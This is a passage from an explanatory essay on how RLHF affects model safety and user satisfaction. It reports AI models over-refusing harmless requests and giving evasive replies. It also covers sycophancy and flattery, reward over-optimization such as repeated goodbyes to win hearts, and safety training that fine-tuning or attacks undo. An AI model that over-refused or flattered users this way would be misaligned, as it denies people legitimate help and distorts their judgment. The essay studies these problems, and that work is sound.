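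Meta's separate safety reward model for Llama 2 served a similar purpose with a simpler rule. The reward was the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as a safety prompt or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Meta also varied the amount of safety data in the RLHF stage while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. With more safety data, the model's safety scores improved and its helpfulness scores held steady. This is unusually direct evidence that the safety data caused the improvement, though the scores came from Meta's own reward models.

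### GPT-4's safety figures

According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

None of these figures isolates the effect of RLHF. GPT-3.5 was also trained with RLHF, and GPT-4 differed from it in its base model and training data as well as its safety training. In that safety training, OpenAI supplemented human feedback with rewards from GPT-4 classifiers, which checked answers against a written rubric and rewarded the model both for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

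### Over-refusal

Models that refuse too much have often learned to do so from their raters' choices. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier assistant often avoided controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful prompts. The data used to train a reward model on such choices doesn't directly include the reason for a refusal. If most of the prompts that should be refused contain words such as "kill" or "bomb", the reward model can learn to favor refusal whenever those words appear.

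Meta measured this side effect, the refusal of harmless requests, in its Llama 2 experiment. On ordinary requests, the rate stayed below 0.1% however much safety data Meta used. On 210 harmless prompts that sounded risky, it ranged from 15% to 27% and generally rose with the amount of safety data.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to detect when models refuse safe requests. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The largest Llama 2 chat model, with Meta's original system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 22% in part. Without the system prompt, outright refusals fell to 14%, so much of the excessive refusal came from the prompt rather than from safety training.

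*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 80,000 prompts. Among the models it tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Most developers at the time had made their models safer partly by making them refuse more prompts of every kind.

By late 2025 the leading models scored close to the maximum of 1 on *XSTest*, according to Stanford University scores collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The collection also reports an average across five tests, including HarmBench, which measures how models respond to harmful requests.

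| Model | HarmBench | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on both tests, so a model can refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The averages are misleading. Grok 4's average of 0.84, for example, combines four scores above 0.9 with a score of 0.40 on HarmBench.

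### Rules, policies and safe completions

OpenAI has tried three ways of reducing harm without the excess refusals. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They had found human comparisons a clumsy way to convey detailed rules. For example, in one batch of data on self-harm, some raters favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

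Mu and colleagues instead broke the desired behaviour into small statements a language model could check, such as that a refusal contains an apology or sounds judgmental. They combined the results into a safety score, using a weighted sum, and added it to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model.

The comparison with human feedback is a fair one because only the source of the safety reward changed. The model trained on human safety data gave no unsafe answers in the evaluation but handled only 84.7% of harmless prompts without over-refusing. The rule-based version managed about 97% on both measures. Mu and colleagues combined the two measures in an F1 score, which penalizes imbalance. For the human-feedback model it is

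$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 100 \times 84.7}{100 + 84.7} \approx 91.7,$$

compared with 97.1 for the rules. The rules were better overall but slightly less safe, and a developer worried about catastrophic misuse might reasonably prefer the worse F1 score.

Deliberative alignment, which teaches the model a written policy to reason about, came with large gains in both responding safely to harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, responded safely to 93.4% of its most challenging harmful prompts, up from 71.4% for GPT-4o. It also answered 97.6% of the harmless edge cases in *XSTest*, up from 92.4%. This again compares two different models, and o1-preview had learned to reason at length about everything, so some of the improvement might have come from better reasoning rather than from a change in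 the safety training.

OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. Refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request or refuse it. This works badly when the user's intent is unclear, because answering could help a bomber and refusing could fail a hobbyist. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display.

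Safe-completion training evaluates the model's answer rather than the user. It scores each answer for helpfulness and safety, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. Suppose full firing instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general advice with a referral to the manufacturer's guidance scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The model learns to help as much as it safely can, because a bare refusal rarely gets the highest reward.

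According to OpenAI, the method made models safer on such dual-use questions, their remaining failures less severe and their answers substantially more helpful overall. The evidence includes comparisons of released models and internal experiments that changed only the safety training. Because of those experiments, it is better suited to showing cause than o1-preview's scores are. As with the rule-based rewards, OpenAI compared the method with its own earlier one.

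### How deep does safety training go?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that a low rate of harmful answers might conceal a superficial change. A word-by-word comparison of answers to harmful requests found that chat models differed greatly from their base models over the first few words and much less after that. Llama 2 7B Chat opened about 96% of its refusals with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot".

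Starting an answer with the first words of a refusal can prevent most harmful answers, even in a model with no safety training. Llama 2's base model, which had none, gave harmful answers to about 69% of the test requests, but to only about 16% when its answers were made to start with "I cannot". A base model continues text plausibly, and a sentence that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing little more than the opening of its answers.

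The KL penalty may encourage this shortcut. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties at each word. Suppose the starting model opens with a refusal 30% of the time and training raises this to 99.9%. The divergence from that single choice is about 1.2, so a penalty weight of 0.1 lowers the reward by only 0.12. If the rest of the refusal follows naturally, changing anything later in the answer gains little.

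Shallow changes are also easy to undo, even by accident. In an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The model's rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A company that fine-tunes a safe model for its own use may therefore make it unsafe, and should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

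Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried to fix this by training the chat model on answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal, so that it learned to recover at any point. The success rate of one family of attacks fell from 42–57% to 3–5%, but that of a different kind fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell by about two points.

These experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, and the strongest models are now trained differently. A reasoning model can consider the request and the relevant policy before it starts its answer, so its refusals may depend less on a stock opening. OpenAI also trains against automated attackers. To check that GPT-6 Astra had not merely memorized their methods, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused at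 high rates.

The reply is convincing for attacks on a model that its developer controls, but it does not address the effect of further training. Anyone who has a model's weights can continue to train it, and a model that reliably refused harmful requests at release may not do so after it is modified.

### Who decides what counts as harmful?

All these results depend on how harm is defined. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that the definition used in RLHF is vague and that developers pass the responsibility for defining harm to raters. They extend the criticism to Constitutional AI, where the feedback model picks the less harmful of two answers even if both are harmful. They also object to its principle about a wise and polite person, because these virtues can conflict and politeness does not prevent harm.

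A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons has no point on its scale that means "acceptable", because only the differences between rewards count. Other kinds of human feedback can avoid this limitation. The raters in *Safe RLHF* labeled each answer as harmful or harmless as well as ranking the pair, so they could reject both answers.

Other parts of the critique are harder to answer by changing the method. Some harms arise from how a society uses a system and can't be seen in any single answer. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also worry that training may reduce hate speech in Western settings but fall short in places with fewer resources. InstructGPT gives some grounds for this worry, because its labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues themselves suggested that when a text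 affects a minority group, that group's judgments might deserve more weight.

Since the critique appeared in June 2024, companies have written down much more about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public, so outsiders can quote them when a model falls short. For users under 18, OpenAI turns the Model Spec's principles into stricter rules on topics such as eating disorders, emotional reliance and dangerous challenges, and tests the model against them. This is far more specific than asking crowdworkers to judge harm as they see fit.

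Written specifications do more to reduce vagueness than to settle who should decide the rules. The company still writes the rules and grades the model's responses against them. OpenAI's main safety measure is the share of responses that do not violate its own policies. A higher score means the model follows those policies more closely, which makes people safer only to the extent that the policies are right.

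### Safety results in 2026

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. It also did better in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message revealed the danger. OpenAI ran its main tests without outside filters, so the gains come from the model itself. But it built those tests, like its test of factual errors, from cases that earlier models had handled badly, which favors a newer model.

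Astra also resisted 99.79% of attempts to plant malicious instructions in material it reads while working, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once at the old rate and about a 19% chance at the new one.

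Progress has not been steady. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal, but also some regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in child safety. It dealt with these problems mostly by changing the Claude app's system prompt, so the same model can behave less safely in other companies' products, which do not use that prompt.

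A more serious lapse appeared during tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested versions with and without OpenAI's outside filters (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Without the filters, an early version rarely refused requests on a test of biological misuse, although comparable versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The updated version without filters refused every request on the test.

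Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout. A user of the finished product could not have told whether the model declined by itself or depended entirely on a filter. Refusal rates for a product are therefore poor evidence about its training unless the developer also publishes results with the filters off.

Filters bring back over-refusal in another form. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. If they triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in a thousand were dangerous, at least 97.5% of the affected sessions would be harmless. Anthropic reduces the inconvenience by passing these requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of blocking them.

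## Does RLHF make users more satisfied?

Training a chatbot on its users' reactions can bring more likes and return visits, but answers that please users are not always good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even though it had done well in trials with users.

AWS's heading "Enhances user satisfaction" could refer to a hired rater's choice between two answers, a user's immediate reaction, or the user's opinion after acting on the answer. Most of the published evidence concerns hired raters, such as those who preferred InstructGPT to its SFT version 73% of the time. Those raters had not asked the questions and would not be affected by the answers. Users are affected, but they usually press a thumbs-up button just after reading, before acting on the answer.

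### Conversation length and return visits

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, ran experiments on the app of Chai Research, where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, the model from AWS's small test, fine-tuned here on novels. The researchers trained reward models on the app's records, rather than on human comparisons of answers, to predict whether a user would continue the conversation after a reply or press a button to get a different one.

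The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling, so the experiments tested the reward models without reinforcement learning.

In the longest experiment, the team gave each group of new users either the plain chatbot or one of three versions with different reward models, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the plain chatbot.

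| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back. A long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it or that the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the user. The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 percentage points, so predicting both events was not clearly better than predicting retries alone. The changes are also relative, so if 10% of the plain chatbot's users were still active on day 30, an increase of 30.3% would bring that to about 13%.

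Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. Four-star ratings made up 84.3% of the total, so a low rating was more informative than a high one. A reward model trained to recognize four-star replies had no clear effect on the length of conversations (+1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points). One trained to recognize replies with at least three stars, in order to avoid the worst ones, lengthened conversations by 9.8%.

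The experiments are good evidence that a reward model trained on users' behaviour can change that behaviour. They are weaker evidence of satisfaction, because people may return to an artificial friend out of enjoyment, habit or loneliness. Behaviour also depends on more than the quality of the replies, since conversations became 3% shorter when the team added a one-second delay. The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where some results should be.

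### Meta's heart reactions

Meta trained a model on users' reactions to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. Users can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because they were associated with return visits. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

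The team trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety trained on annotators' comparisons. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, differing only in the weight given to the heart predictions, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

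| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The headline gain of 28%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, is too large to be due to chance. The smaller gain of 9.7% is less certain, with a 95% interval from below 1% to about 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can send dozens, so the true interval is wider.

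Helpfulness scores fell as users gave more hearts, and safety scores also fell. The fall in helpfulness matters more for AWS's claim because the helpfulness score predicts which answers annotators would prefer. Pleasing hired raters and pleasing users are therefore different goals, at least when a model is trained heavily for one of them.

The goodbyes are a case of over-optimization. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have received one. The version that put the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

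Goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts, though. Their share of replies rose by about two percentage points, and each drew about twice as many hearts as an average reply, so they would account for roughly 2 of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues attribute most of the increase to tone. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. The increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

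The reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely heart a refusal. Meta relied on its other reward models to compensate. Even the version with no weight on hearts was trained using those models, so the experiment measures what users' reactions add to existing preference tuning. It does not show whether users would have been less satisfied without any preference tuning.

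### Follow-up messages to ChatGPT

A user's next message can also show whether an answer satisfied them. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes a study by Chatterji and colleagues that used an automatic classifier to estimate satisfaction from these messages. By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was highest, at seven to one, for conversations in which people expressed themselves, and lowest for multimedia and technical help.

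A ratio of four to one means that at least 80% of the interactions classified as good or bad were good. The true share may be lower, because a user who gives up without complaining leaves no message to classify. The difference between subjects may partly reflect how easily people can spot a bad answer. Users can complain about code as soon as it fails to run, but they may not find out for months that advice about a friendship was bad.

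The ratio improved over time, but ChatGPT's models, features and users also changed. The study describes how satisfied people seemed with a product trained with many methods, so it can't isolate RLHF's contribution.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the use of user feedback went wrong. OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT on several rewards at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow its written Model Spec, and please users. In an update to GPT-4o, one of those models, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and included fresher data.

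The update's scores on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their ratings, choices and usage with other people's. None of OpenAI's expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

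OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions, and it relied on the numbers. Interconnects was somewhat sympathetic, noting that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with an odd model and that relying on qualitative judgments "feels risky".

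The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage data and users' feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time.

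In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the model had become sycophantic because the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account adds that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. In OpenAI's early assessment, they weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

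OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so the reward is a plausible but unproven cause. The episode also does not show that every reward model encourages flattery, since OpenAI said the main one had limited it.

The episode does show a weakness in the A/B test. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up to decide whether the training had worked, so a good result was expected even if nothing else improved. The count also gives every rating equal weight, so a thumbs-up from a user whose reckless plan the model praised counts as much as one from a user whose code now runs.

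OpenAI's emphasis on short-term feedback is only part of the explanation. The problem became obvious within two days of the full release, so detecting it didn't require waiting months for users to change their minds. Someone needed to read the conversations and ask whether the answers were good for the users. OpenAI promised to do more of this. It said that problems with personality, deception or hallucination could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and let some users volunteer to try models early. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

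### Why agreement wins comparisons

Hired raters can encourage sycophancy too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing human preference data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Selecting or training for higher reward sometimes made answers less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably contributed to the sycophancy.

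A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose that raters choose an answer that agrees with a mistaken user over an equally well-written correction 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. Before RLHF, the model agrees with such users 20% of the time, so the ratio of agreements to corrections is 0.25. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the best possible model under the usual objective has a ratio of

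$$0.25 \times e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 1.85,$$

which means that it agrees about 65% of the time. Raters who seem nearly indifferent can thus turn an occasional fault into the model's usual behaviour.

Preference data only partly explains sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of models from five open families, covering the stages from base model through SFT and preference tuning to release. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One is capitulation, in which a model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. It was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. Some of these had been through SFT but not yet preference tuning, so training a model to imitate example answers may be enough to produce capitulation.

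Yao and colleagues also checked whether models changed their answers more readily when their confidence was low, as a reasonable person would. When the user's objection named a different answer, most of the post-trained models dropped high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. A user who asks "Are you sure it isn't Sydney?" may therefore get a new answer without giving any reason why the first one was wrong.

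Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreement is often correct. A model that changes a wrong answer after a correction is doing what its user needs, but a simple count of changed answers would include it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways researchers have defined sycophancy for testing, and argues that it is hard to separate from related behaviour. The paper also objects that the research did not ask people how they perceived the answers, even though flattery happens between people.

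### Flattering advice and people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied "social sycophancy", in which a model approves of the user's actions or self-image rather than agreeing with a factual claim. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Given 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that took a clear position.

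The study's best-known figure comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. On 2,000 posts where the community had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models could give only one of two verdicts, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Random guessing would have sided with the writer about 50% of the time, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models were flattering the writers or judging poorly. The results for harmful actions and ordinary requests for advice, where the models wrote full answers, are stronger evidence.

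The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed them, then read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

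| Effect of the approving version | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% to +15% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the approving version more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who got disapproving answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approving ones. Neither a friendly tone nor telling participants that the answer came from a person or an AI made a significant difference to these judgments. Some participants described the approving model as "objective" or "honest".

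People rated the approving answers higher while becoming less willing to repair a relationship. This is the most important result for RLHF because a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score approving answers higher. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened in commercial models, though their experiments changed only a model's instructions and involved no training.

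The comparison was somewhat unnatural because the disapproving chatbot had instructions to condemn the user's behaviour whatever it had been. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to think well of themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version of the chatbot, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval. It is unclear, then, how much of the effect came from approval and how much from disapproval. The gap in quality ratings is also modest, given that one chatbot supported users and the other criticised them. People might well prefer a tactful adviser who sometimes disagrees to either chatbot.

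### High ratings and later regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same conflict in people's ratings of Claude. They focused on conversations that might weaken a person's judgment by confirming false beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. In one common pattern, users asked Claude what to text a romantic partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message.

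Of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, only 0.076% carried a severe risk of Claude confirming false beliefs. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting a user's view of reality, and outright invention was rare.

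The team analyzed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects.

The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values. These users often expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". The share was above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and most of them still held the belief. Ratings can therefore help developers detect harm that users have recognized, but they may favor responses that cause unrecognized harm.

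This study observed conversations and did not vary the answers, so it can't show that risky answers caused the high ratings. Someone looking for validation may give more thumbs-up whatever Claude replies. Users who rate answers are also self-selected. Another language model classified the conversations, and the check on its accuracy was lenient. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale had only four levels.

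Two longer trials found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being, according to Sharma and McCain's team. In the first, run by Luettgau and colleagues and cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. The second, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), varied how strongly a model encouraged users to form a relationship with it and tracked their preferences over 20 daily sessions.

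Well-being is a demanding standard, because a chatbot can help with a task such as fixing a spreadsheet without making the user happier a month later. The trials are more relevant to companionship and personal advice, where Meta's users gave the most additional hearts. Neither trial compared a model before and after RLHF.

### Can developers train sycophancy out?

Sycophancy is an avoidable result of learning from people, because developers choose the raters, their instructions and the comparisons to keep. They could remove comparisons in which the winning answer only agreed with the user, or have raters check the facts before they choose. Instructions to raters affect what a model learns. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, were told to reward humility, and the model learned to hedge.

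Filtering is harder when the unwanted preference runs through much of the data. Meta tried to remove examples that taught its heart model to give proper refusals low scores, but this helped only marginally. Giving hearts less weight worked better. At a weight of 0.1, the language model lost little helpfulness and did not repeat its goodbyes as it did at 0.3.

Developers can also penalize sycophancy directly or train against it with synthetic examples. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) cites papers whose titles report success with each approach. The penalties were based on linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. As the 2025 paper's title suggests, a remedy for one kind of sycophancy may not work on another. A model could learn to stand by correct facts when users object and still tell users they were right when they treated someone badly.

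Sharma and McCain's team tested whether an ordinary reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer. The selected answers were about as likely to weaken the user's judgment as answers picked at random. This is better than users' ratings would suggest, since those favored the risky conversations. But the reward model did not reliably select the better answers among the 32. The prompts were artificial, and the team warns that because the automatic grader was inconsistent, the true effect may be smaller than measured.

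Newer models may do better than these results imply. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. When a developer reports an improvement, it matters which behaviour the test covers and whether the model still accepts valid corrections.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will stop their models from flattering users without outside pressure, because flattery brings users back. They want regulators to require tests for it before release. OpenAI did withdraw a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in its trials, which is partial evidence against their pessimism. But it did so after a public backlash, which milder flattery might not have caused.

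A more direct remedy would be to reward models for answers that users still value later. Sharma and McCain's team recommend research on this, and Han and colleagues suggest trying retention and trust as signals next. Han and colleagues say companies start with hearts because long-term signals such as retention are much harder for a reward model to predict. A heart is given to one reply, but whether someone returns next week may depend on many replies, a competitor's new product or a holiday, so it is hard to tell which sentence made the difference.
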